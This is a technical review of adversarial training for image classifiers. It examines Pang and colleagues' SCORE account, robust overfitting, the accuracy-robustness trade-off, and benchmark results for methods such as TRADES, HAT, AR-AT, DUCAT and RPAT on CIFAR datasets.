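According to Pang and colleagues, the standard robust error starts well above C, and reducing it at that stage lowers the upper bound on SCORE, so accuracy and robustness can improve together. Once the error falls below C, the lower bound takes effect and the network becomes smoother than the true distribution. With KL training, SCORE can be zero only if the robust error is at least C²/2, which is 0.18 in the two-point example. They recommend stopping before that point, when the robust error equals that of the true distribution, which is 0.269 in the example.

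Their toy runs fit this account. With the Euclidean distance between distributions as the loss, C was about 0.12. SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 steps, then began to rise as the standard robust error fell below C. With KL training, SCORE began to rise when the robust error was close to that of the true distribution.

But these runs don't reproduce what Rice, Wong and Kolter observed, which was a rise in the standard robust error on new images. In the toy runs, that error kept falling and only SCORE rose. With 60,000 examples of a one-dimensional problem, the standard robust error would be almost the same on new data as on the training data, so the error on new data should keep falling too. Over-smoothing might accompany robust overfitting, but the gap between training and test images must come from the limited training set. SCORE can also rise without any prediction changing. In the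 two-point example, it rises from 0 to 0.3 while the model keeps predicting class 1 at both points.

Pang and colleagues don't claim that their explanation is conclusive, and there are several competing ones. The closest is in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), which starts from the same mismatch and treats it as label noise. Adversarial training gives an altered image the label of the original, even if the true label distribution has changed. In the two-point example, 90% of the training examples that the attacker moves from a to b are labeled class 1, though only 60% should be.

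Networks that train long enough can memorise noisy labels, which makes them less accurate on new images. The label-noise account can therefore explain the gap between training and test images, which SCORE's account does not. The label-noise paper also describes robust overfitting as the early part of a longer pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again. Its remedy replaces the original labels with adjusted probabilities from the model. But both accounts require the true probabilities to change noticeably within B(x), and nobody has measured whether they do.

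Other explanations of robust overfitting don't depend on changing probabilities. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) compares training under weak attacks, which doesn't produce robust overfitting, with training under strong attacks, which does. Most training examples have a small loss under weak attacks, but the distribution of losses is clearly different under strong ones. The paper uses this difference to look for the training examples that cause the overfitting.

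*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead studies features that several classes share. It also shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is milder at 2/255 than at larger bounds. Pang and colleagues' account would predict this, because C can only grow as B(x) grows. The label-noise account would predict it too, so the result can't distinguish between them.

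Chen and colleagues reduce robust overfitting by adding smoothing, which counts against over-smoothing as the main cause. The question was still open in February 2026, when *Does Order Matter* (2026) listed several other explanations, including training dynamics and the complexity of the function that a robust network has to represent.

### The hard-label assumption

Pang and colleagues still evaluate models by the usual robust accuracy. The 0-1 form of SCORE counts an input x as an error if B(x) contains a point x' where the model's predicted class differs from the most probable class. This is the error-region risk of Diochnos and colleagues, with the Bayes-optimal classifier's predictions as the true labels.

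Pang and colleagues then assume that the most probable class never changes within B(x), which they describe as widely accepted. Under this assumption, x' and x have the same correct class, so the 0-1 form of SCORE equals the usual robust error. The true distribution minimizes both, and RobustBench does not need a new measure.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes a related distinction. Robustness can mean being correct at every nearby point, or it can mean being correct at x and giving the same answer nearby. The paper considers the first harder to achieve, especially when labels are uncertain. SCORE avoids part of this difficulty by comparing probabilities, so a model doesn't have to predict the outcome of a random label.

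The hard-label assumption simplifies evaluation, but it weakens the claim that the standard definition causes the loss of accuracy. The assumption is in effect the margin condition under which Theorem 3 of Suggala and colleagues rules out a trade-off. For the logistic loss, the theorem also requires the class probabilities to stay at least a fixed distance from one half.

The theorem's objective is close to the one used in practice. It averages the worst-case loss over labelled examples, so the attacker sees the label, as in the cross-entropy form of Mądry and colleagues. Suggala and colleagues state the theorem for two classes but consider the extension to more classes straightforward. The theorem assumes that the learner can choose any function and knows the exact average loss over the distribution.

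Pang and colleagues use the KL form, which Theorem 3 doesn't cover, but a short argument gives a similar result for two classes. Suppose the more probable class always has a true probability of at least 0.6. Wherever a model gives that class less than 0.6, we can raise the output to 0.6. Every input from which an attacker can reach such a point has the same more probable class, so the new output is closer to the true distribution at all of those inputs. None of the KL divergences therefore increases.

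The altered model predicts the right class for every input, and its standard robust error is no higher than before. The same change can't increase the TRADES objective, because it lowers the clean loss and never moves the outputs for two inputs in B(x) further apart.

Pang and colleagues' assumption and these results together imply that the standard definition can't make an unrestricted model with unlimited data lose accuracy, so any loss must have a further cause. Pang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

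The argument still fails without the assumption. In the version of the two-point example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the true distribution has a SCORE of zero but a robust error of 100% under the usual measure. In this case, SCORE removes the conflict by allowing prediction changes that RobustBench would count as errors.

Pang and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They say that SCORE reconciles robustness and accuracy only on average over the true distribution, and that a shortage of training data can still cause a trade-off in practice. They expect a model trained with SCORE to approach the true distribution as data accumulate. Direct published criticism of SCORE seems scarce. For example, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes it as one of several developments in adversarial training, without disputing the argument.

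### From distorted probabilities to wrong predictions

The two-point example doesn't support the idea that flattened probabilities leave less room for error and so cause a network with limited data to make more mistakes. Flattening lowers the probability of class 1 at a from 0.9 to 0.75, but raises it at b from 0.6 to 0.75. If limited data make every output wrong by up to 0.15, a network trained to match the true probabilities might output 0.45 at b and predict the wrong class. A network trained to match the flattened probabilities would output at least 0.60 at both points and predict the right class at each.

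More generally, when several distributions share a most probable class, that class leads in their average by at least its smallest lead in any of them. Flattening can therefore widen the smallest leads. If flattening does reduce accuracy, a more likely reason is the shape of the function that the network has to learn, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' staircase example.

The training loss may also contribute to the drop in accuracy, because networks are trained to minimise a smooth loss but are evaluated by their error rate. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that for any convex loss, including the logistic loss, there are distributions on which minimising the adversarial loss doesn't minimise the robust error.

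Suppose both classes have probability 0.5 at a and at b. Always predicting the same class gives 50% robust error. A model with a tiny positive score at a and a tiny negative score at b has almost the lowest possible logistic loss, but an attacker can make all its correct predictions wrong, so its robust error is 100%.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, under reasonable conditions on the distribution, a convex loss works if and only if the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique in a particular sense. Under the definition in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), two such classifiers count as the same if every classifier between them also has the lowest robust error. In the example, always predicting class 1 and always predicting class 2 both have the lowest robust error, but predicting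 class 1 only at a has a higher one, so uniqueness fails.

This problem probably can't explain the loss of accuracy if hard labels don't change within B(x). As long as the two classes are never exactly equally probable, all the most robust classifiers then agree on almost every input and on every point an attacker can move it to. Differences elsewhere don't matter, so these classifiers count as the same, and minimising the logistic loss should work whenever Frank's conditions hold.

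*On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) argues that the trade-off comes from the models. It describes the trade-off as an approximation error from using continuous functions, which would vanish if learners gave up continuity. The scores of ordinary neural networks are continuous, so the argument could apply to them. But if hard labels never change within B(x), inputs with different correct classes are more than 2ε apart, and a continuous score can change sign between them. Continuity could then cause a loss only if there were also a limit on how steep or complicated the network's function can be.

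## Training methods that relax local invariance

If requiring local invariance causes the loss of accuracy, a training method that relaxes the requirement should raise clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. Several groups have built methods with roughly this aim, and their experiments can test this prediction.

A fair test needs a baseline with the same network, data and training schedule. It also needs to report both clean and robust accuracy, because lowering β in TRADES also raises clean accuracy, usually while reducing robustness. AutoAttack can directly attack most of the methods below, because they change only the training and leave an ordinary classifier. If a method also changes how the network's outputs become a prediction, the attack should account for that. The method also has to relax invariance within B(x), which several of those below don't do.

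### Squared error in place of the KL divergence

Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with squared error in plain adversarial training and in TRADES with β = 6. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. The figures are averages over five runs. In some runs they also clipped the loss values.

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
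|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Plain adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| Plain adversarial training | Squared error, clipped | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75% | 49.57% |

With clipping, TRADES gained 2.28 points of clean accuracy and 0.43 points of robust accuracy. The gain in clean accuracy is many times the spread between runs. Plain adversarial training also gained about a point of robust accuracy with clipping, but its clean accuracy hardly changed.

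Using squared error doesn't remove the invariance requirement, even though the TRADES result appears to match the prediction. Plain adversarial training still compares the output at x' with the label of x, and the TRADES penalty is still zero only when the outputs at x and x' are equal.

Squared error does change the penalty for a given deviation. Suppose the network's probability for one of two classes falls by 0.05 within B(x). If it falls from 0.55 to 0.50, both the KL divergence and the squared error are about 0.005. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.94, the squared error is still 0.005 but the KL divergence is 0.033. Squared error therefore penalizes deviations less, relative to the KL divergence, where the network is confident, so a β of 6 may impose a weaker penalty than it does with the KL divergence. The loss on the unaltered image also changes, which makes the balance between the two terms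 hard to compare.

Another possible reason for the gain has nothing to do with invariance. With two classes and a hard label, the gradient of each loss shows how strongly an example pushes up the score of the correct class relative to the other:

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Squared error | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
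| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the examples the network gets most wrong, while squared error gives those very little weight and gives more to the uncertain ones. In adversarial training, many altered images are still misclassified at the end, and a loss that gives them little weight may let the network fit the rest better.

### Learning rates and true distances

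Pang and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.05 for squared error and 0.1 for the KL divergence, having found that the losses work best at different rates. They chose the rates from a set of runs with plain adversarial training, measured with ten steps of PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy:

| Loss | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 82.74% / 53.02% | 83.21% / 51.52% | 82.65% / 47.45% |
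| Squared error | 80.59% / 54.63% | 83.38% / 54.01% | 81.43% / 51.13% |
| Euclidean (l2) distance | 75.91% / 52.16% | 77.98% / 52.74% | 78.45% / 51.13% |
| l1 distance | 58.51% / 43.87% | 64.88% / 46.77% | 70.02% / 47.76% |

At matched learning rates, training with squared error gave higher robustness at all three rates, by 1.6 to 3.7 points. Clean accuracy was 0.2 points higher at a rate of 0.05 and lower at the other two. Squared error therefore mainly improves robustness in plain adversarial training and clean accuracy in TRADES. A method that worked by removing an unnecessary demand for invariance would be more likely to raise clean accuracy in both.

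The bounds on SCORE hold most directly for losses that are true distances, but these losses performed worst. Training with the l1 distance gave clean accuracy 12 to 24 points lower than training with the KL divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, reached 79.41% clean accuracy at a rate of 0.1, but its square root, which is a true distance, reached only 53.06%.

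As Pang and colleagues argue, the gradients probably explain this. The gradient of the l1 distance with respect to the correct class's probability is the same size at 10% and at 90%, whereas the gradients of cross-entropy and squared error are both nine times larger at 10%. If this explanation is right, how the gradient behaves matters more to the result than closeness to SCORE.

The same runs show how much the step size matters. Against a hard label, the l1 distance is exactly twice the maximum-norm distance, so switching between them at a fixed learning rate amounts to changing the step size. At a learning rate of 0.05, one gave 64.88% clean accuracy and the other 59.75%. Differences of a point or two between losses could therefore easily come from tuning.

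### Larger networks and a lower β

The larger gains come from wide residual networks trained with a million synthetic images. The baselines are Rebuffi and colleagues' 2021 models. Pang and colleagues adopted the baselines' training code, used squared error in TRADES and tried lower values of β. Each cell again lists clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, but robust accuracy is now measured under AutoAttack. The two numbers in a network's name are its depth and width multiplier.

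| Dataset and network | Rebuffi and colleagues | Squared error, β = 4 | Squared error, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.97% / 60.73% | 88.10% / 61.51% | 88.61% / 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 86.94% / 63.58% | 88.57% / 63.74% | 89.01% / 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.18% / 30.81% | 62.08% / 31.40% | 63.66% / 31.08% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.46% / 33.49% | 63.99% / 33.65% | 65.56% / 33.05% |

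At β = 4, clean and robust accuracy are both higher than the baseline in every row. At β = 3, clean accuracy is higher still, but the larger network is slightly less robust than its baseline on both datasets. The new models trained for half as many epochs, which probably puts them at a disadvantage.

These comparisons change the loss and β together, and there is no KL run at β = 3 or 4 to separate their effects. On the smaller network, squared error with β = 6 gave 86.64% clean and 60.78% robust accuracy, only 0.67 and 0.05 points above the baseline. With β = 3, its clean accuracy was 2.64 points above the baseline. If the baseline also used β = 6, the common setting, most of that 2.64-point gap comes from the baseline's higher β and not from the KL divergence.

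Lowering β relaxes invariance, so this series tests the prediction directly. Lowering β from 6 to 4 raised clean accuracy by 1.25 points and robust accuracy by 0.33. Lowering it from 4 to 2 raised clean accuracy by another 1.39 points, to 89.28%, but reduced robust accuracy by 0.98, to 60.13%. The usual setting of β = 6 therefore demanded more invariance than robust accuracy required, but lowering β below 4 traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

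How much of the demand for local invariance is unnecessary seems to depend on the network and the data. In the TRADES experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which used a ResNet-18 and no synthetic images, lowering β from 5 to 1 reduced robust accuracy by six points. Pang and colleagues note that, by contrast, a low β preserves robustness when the network is large and is trained on generated data. If the definition of robust error alone caused the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, there would be no obvious reason for network size to matter.

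Most later methods have not adopted squared error as their main training loss. The dummy-class and smooth-perception methods described below both use cross-entropy on the altered images by default. The smooth-perception method, introduced in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025), also uses squared error in an added penalty, but Wang and Liu found that the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and cosine similarity worked about as well there.

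### Excess margin beyond the perturbation set

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is based on a different explanation for the loss of accuracy. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training pushes a network's decision boundary unnecessarily far from the data in certain adversarial directions, and they attribute the loss to this excess margin.

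HAT adds a term to the TRADES objective. For each training photograph x, the attack finds a perturbation δ, and doubling it gives a helper example at x + 2δ. According to *HALO* (2025), the helper's label is the class that an ordinary, non-robust network predicts at x + δ, which is often wrong for x.

Suppose the attack shifts the colour values of a cat photograph by eight levels and the ordinary network classifies the result as a dog. TRADES trains the new network to output "cat" at eight levels, and the helper term trains it to output "dog" at 16. Together, the two terms tend to place the boundary between eight and 16 levels. TRADES alone has no term that stops the boundary from moving further out.

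On CIFAR-10, HAT seems to add two or three points of clean accuracy over TRADES at about the same robustness. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT at 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18, compared with 81.47% and 49.14% for Pang and colleagues' TRADES baseline. With a WRN-34-10, it lists HAT at 86.12% and 51.75%, while *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) reports 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES. These figures come from separate papers with different training schedules, but *HALO* also describes HAT as having similar robust accuracy to TRADES and a better trade-off.

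Other work supports this diagnosis. Existing remedies for robust overfitting tend to lower clean accuracy. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, report that adding helper examples to these remedies raised it again without compromising robust accuracy. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, likewise blame a large and unnecessary increase in the margin, and train towards a moderate one instead. The plots by Stutz and colleagues fit this diagnosis less well because they showed adversarial examples just beyond the edge of B(x), but they covered only a few inputs.

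Like TRADES, HAT trains the model to give the same answer throughout B(x), so it doesn't relax local invariance. It differs only in how it trains the model outside B(x). The standard robust error ignores points that lie outside every perturbation set, so a sufficiently flexible model could minimise it without any excess margin. The excess margin must therefore come from how a real network fits a limited number of photographs. Any accuracy HAT recovers is evidence that limited data or limited models caused that part of the accuracy loss.

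### Pursuing invariance more carefully

Waseda and colleagues also require invariance, and they think the drop in accuracy comes from how networks learn it. They began with a simple objective that combined a classification loss on the altered image, another on the unaltered image, and a penalty on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two. They identified two problems with this objective.

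The penalty can fall because the representation of the altered image moves towards that of the clean image, as the designer intends. It can also fall because the clean representation moves towards the altered one, which makes the clean representation less useful for classification. During training, the penalty and the classification losses pulled more than 40% of the network's parameters in opposite directions. Waseda and colleagues traced this conflict to the movement of the clean representation. They kept the penalty from causing that movement with a stop-gradient operation, which treats the clean representation as a constant in computing the penalty's gradient.

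The other problem is with batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the mean and spread of the current batch of images. These statistics differ between clean and altered images, so those of a mixed batch suit neither. Waseda and colleagues gave the clean images their own normalization layers during training and discarded those layers afterwards, so the deployed network is an ordinary classifier.

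They tested the changes one at a time on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Gradient similarity ranges from −1, when the gradients of the penalty and the classification losses point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objective | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient only | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
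| Separate normalization only | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient removed most of the conflict but lowered both clean and robust accuracy when used alone, so the conflict can't be the whole problem. Making both changes raised clean accuracy by 2.58 points and robust accuracy by 2.80 points on the same network and data. Adding a small network that predicts the clean representation from the altered one raised clean accuracy further, to 87.23%, and left robust accuracy at 49.30%.

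The complete method, asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training (AR-AT), also applies the penalty to several layers. Waseda and colleagues compared it with TRADES under AutoAttack, and also tried it with weight averaging, which uses the average of the network's weights over part of training. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy:

| Dataset and network | TRADES | AR-AT | AR-AT with weight averaging |
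|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.25% / 48.54% | 87.82% / 49.02% | 86.44% / 50.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 84.33% / 51.75% | 90.89% / 50.77% | 90.06% / 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.74% / 23.60% | 67.51% / 23.38% | 67.17% / 24.36% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 57.61% / 26.88% | 72.51% / 24.18% | 72.37% / 27.31% |

Clean accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points without weight averaging, but clean and robust accuracy both rose in only one of the four comparisons. Both rose in all four when weight averaging was added, although the TRADES baselines didn't use it. Even so, the clean gains are much larger than any that Pang and colleagues got from squared error.

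AR-AT achieved this without making the network less invariant. Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the representations of clean and altered images, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.9423 after plain adversarial training and 0.9450 after AR-AT, which had the higher clean accuracy. TRADES was more invariant than either, at 0.9693, and less accurate on clean images. LBGAT, which trains the robust network to imitate an ordinary one, had the lowest similarity, 0.9236, with 85.00% clean accuracy. Among these networks, invariance didn't predict clean accuracy well. The measure covers internal representations rather than output probabilities, so it doesn't directly test over-smoothing.

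They also ran the trained network with the normalization layers meant for clean images, keeping all the other weights the same. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, and robust accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. A small number of parameters can evidently account for much of the difference between an accurate network and a robust one.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports that 5% of a vision transformer's parameters accounted for 67.7% of the accumulated gradient during adversarial training. Wang and colleagues then trained only the parameters with the largest gradients, about 3.6% of the total, without changing the adversarial objective. On CIFAR-10, this produced a more robust model than training every parameter. It also beat LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, by 3.04 points of clean accuracy and 2.83 points of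 robust accuracy under PGD.

The sparse method and AR-AT both improve the trade-off while still requiring that x' get the same answer as x, so that requirement can't have caused the accuracy loss they reverse. Their results suggest that optimisation, meaning how a particular network arrives at its weights, is a possible cause alongside limited models.

### Dummy classes

DUCAT, introduced in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), lets the network give altered images a different class. It adds one dummy class for each real class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. For an unaltered cat image, the network is trained to put most weight on "cat" and some on "dummy cat". For an altered cat image, these weights are reversed. When the network is in use, a separate step converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

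Wang and colleagues were motivated by the finding that different robust networks fail on the same images. They attacked four networks trained with different methods on CIFAR-10. For more than 80% of test images, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed, and up to 40% of the altered images defeated every network. They infer that the shared training objective is at fault because it is too hard to meet. But the networks also shared an architecture and a training set, so a shortage of data or capacity would produce the same overlap.

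DUCAT was added to four existing methods, and the figures are averages of three runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MART is a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to misclassified images. Consistency-AT trains the model to give similar outputs when differently cropped or mirrored copies of an image are attacked.

| Base method | Clean accuracy without DUCAT | Clean accuracy with DUCAT | AutoAttack without DUCAT | AutoAttack with DUCAT |
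|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 77.74% | 47.62% | 48.17% |
| MART | 77.93% | 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% |

Taken at face value, this would be the best evidence for the prediction. The network no longer has to give x and x' the same output distribution, and with plain adversarial training it gained 5.89 points of clean accuracy and 11.87 points of robust accuracy. A gain of nearly 12 points from new labels is surprising, because Wang and colleagues estimate that robustness in the field has usually improved by about one point a year since 2018.

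The robust figures are doubtful because the attack may have had the wrong target. A standard attack is designed to make any output other than "cat" the highest. The easiest one to raise is often "dummy cat", since training has placed it next to "cat". If the attack moves most of the probability from "cat" to "dummy cat", it succeeds by its own criterion, but the final step turns the answer back into "cat". An attacker who knew about that step would treat the two outputs as one and push towards "dog" or "dummy dog".

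*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that AutoAttack and similar tools severely overestimate the robustness of dummy-class defences in general, and it proposes an attack that takes the dummy classes into account. Wang and colleagues mention as an advantage that the final step lies outside the network, where it further hampers attackers, but this protects the model only from someone who doesn't know how the defence works.

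Testing with a familiar attack can be misleading here. When Wang and colleagues gave all altered images purely dummy labels, the network looked very accurate under the ten-step PGD attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They introduced the mixed labels to prevent this.

In the TRADES row, clean accuracy fell by 1.93 points and robust accuracy rose by only 0.55. The TRADES invariance penalty leaves little room for the network to move altered images into dummy classes. The benefit would vanish under this penalty if local invariance caused the accuracy cost, but it would also vanish if the benefit came from attacks ending up in the dummy classes. Robust accuracies under an adapted attack would decide between these explanations, and until then DUCAT is weak evidence for either. The clean gains are real, but they could be the usual result of giving up robustness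 that AutoAttack failed to test.

### Smooth changes within the perturbation set

Wang and Liu based their smooth-perception method on measurements of the squared difference between a network's scores for an image before and after an attack. In an ordinary network under random noise, the scores changed more for images the network then misclassified, as expected. In an adversarially trained network under PGD, they surprisingly changed less for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones.

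Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training over-learns the hard images, making the network treat the perturbation as noise and discard information that could help place the decision boundary. A simpler reading is that the small score changes among the failures may show only where those images started relative to the boundary. An image close to the boundary, or one that the network misclassifies even without an attack, needs little or no change in its scores to end up in the wrong class.

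Their remedy, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), keeps the usual cross-entropy loss on x' and adds a penalty involving the point m halfway between x and x'. If z stands for the network's scores, the penalty is the mean square of

$$2\big(2z(m) - z(x) - z(x')\big).$$

If the score for "cat" is 8 at x and 4 at x', the penalty is smallest when the score at m is 6. The scores then change at a constant rate as the perturbation grows.

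Wang and Liu present their new term as an alternative to requiring perception to stay the same, but it penalises only curvature. It discourages the staircase shape in Raghunathan and colleagues' example, but not flatness as such. A network that scores 8 at all three points incurs no penalty, because a constant function also changes at an even rate. Since the main loss still penalises departures from the original label at x', the whole objective favours invariance at least as much as before.

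RPAT's gains are modest and fairly consistent. Wang and Liu added it to the same four base methods, with the same baseline figures as in the DUCAT paper, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons under the maximum norm, and in 11 of 12 under the Euclidean norm. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, RPAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. The biggest improvement in clean accuracy was 3.20 points, for Consistency-AT on Tiny-ImageNet, where robust accuracy also rose by 1.24 points. The worst result was MART on CIFAR-10, which lost 2.49 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.33 points of robust accuracy.

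RPAT also improved ReBAT, a stronger recent method. With a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. Wang and Liu tested robustness with PGD and AutoAttack. RPAT adds nothing to the deployed network, so there is no obvious mechanism that those attacks would miss.

RPAT raises both clean and robust accuracy over matched baselines, but it does so by penalizing curvature, not by relaxing invariance. The penalty makes the learned function simpler, which tends to help most when data are limited. The result favours the view that adversarial training gives networks more complicated boundaries than they need.

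### Weaker attacks on images near the boundary

One experiment in *Robust Alignment* relaxes invariance within B(x) for selected images. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and selected the training images that it classified correctly but misclassified after an attack that changed them by at most 0.8 colour levels, a tenth of the usual bound. They then varied the strength of the training attack on these boundary images while keeping it at full strength for the others.

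Reducing the perturbation on the boundary images from eight levels to 0.8, or to nothing, had almost no effect on the network's robust accuracy, and a suitably chosen strength improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images instead sharply reduced robustness. Training the network to give the same answer across the full eight levels on boundary images therefore lowered clean accuracy and added hardly any robustness.

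Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to confirming the prediction. Its method resembles Chowdhury and Urner's proposal to require less robustness where the classes are close. Both would make sense if the correct label, or its probability, changes within eight levels of those photographs. But Wang and colleagues chose the images by their distance from the network's own boundary, which may be in the wrong place. A photograph of an unusual frog can lie close to that boundary because the training data contain few frogs like it, even if every image within eight levels plainly shows a frog. Full-strength training on such a photograph may fail because the network has too little data to learn it, and that failure would not be evidence against the definition.

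The full training method combines weaker attacks on boundary images with a new penalty. The program makes two randomly cropped or mirrored copies of a photograph, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies in some proportion. The penalty measures how far the network's output for this blend is from the same blend of its outputs for the two copies before the attack. If the blend is 100% one copy, the penalty measures only how much the attack changes the output for that copy. This is the TRADES penalty, so the new penalty includes local invariance as a special case, despite the stated aim of letting perception change with the perturbation.

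Wang and colleagues report that the method improves both standard and robust accuracy over the same four base methods. It changes the attack strength and the penalty together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the relaxation. Their theoretical argument is about data, not the definition of robust error. Using Schmidt and colleagues' model of two normally distributed classes, they show that a number of unlabelled examples on the order of the square root of the number of dimensions can close the gap between standard and robust learning. Adversarial training conventionally uses no additional images, so in practice altered copies of the training images stand in for the unlabelled examples.

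## Whether image classes are far enough apart for both

In principle, minimizing the standard robust error has to reduce accuracy only if the margin condition fails. Several groups have tried to find out whether photographs meet that condition by measuring distances between images, estimating how much the classes overlap, and asking people what they see.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for any such distribution, there is a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against an attacker who can move each input by up to r.

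Their classifier gives each class i the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}_i\big),$$

where dist is the distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i. It predicts the class with the lowest score. An unaltered cat has a score of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the image by r changes its distance to any class by at most r, so no score changes by more than 1. The score for "cat" is then at most 1 and the others are at least 1. If the classes are slightly more than 2r apart, there can't be a tie.

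A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves. Here the multiple is 1/r, so the scores can vary within B(x) as long as they vary slowly enough for the predicted class to stay the same.

Yang and colleagues checked whether real images are separated by searching four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels, using the maximum norm. They repeated the search after assigning the labels at random. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and Restricted ImageNet has nine classes drawn from ImageNet. Each cell gives the smallest such distance between two training images, then the smallest between a test image and a training image.

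| Dataset | Usual epsilon | Distance needed (2 × epsilon) | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 / 0.812 | 0.231 / 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 / 0.220 | 0.125 / 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 / 0.110 | 0.012 / 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 / 0.224 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

With real labels, every distance between classes exceeds 2ε. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by about 54 levels in at least one colour value, and 2ε is 16 levels. Yang and colleagues left out a few bad examples. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs.

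They also checked that a neural network can represent a suitable classifier. A wide residual network trained on the CIFAR-10 test images reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on those same images, measured with PGD. They acknowledge that this is not a fair test of learning, but it shows that the network is flexible enough to fit these particular images robustly. They conclude that the trade-off isn't inherent and comes from current training methods.

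*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning a robust classifier that works on new images, and it emphasizes the role of training set size.

### What distances between samples can show

The theorem concerns every image that the distribution could produce, but the measured distances come only from images in a dataset, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should be possible.

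The random-label results suggest that the test is too easy to pass. When CIFAR-10 has random labels, no classifier can be right on new images more than 10% of the time, yet the classes still appear to be more than 2ε apart. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is also almost the same, 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with real ones, because photographs with 3,072 colour values are far apart whatever their labels.

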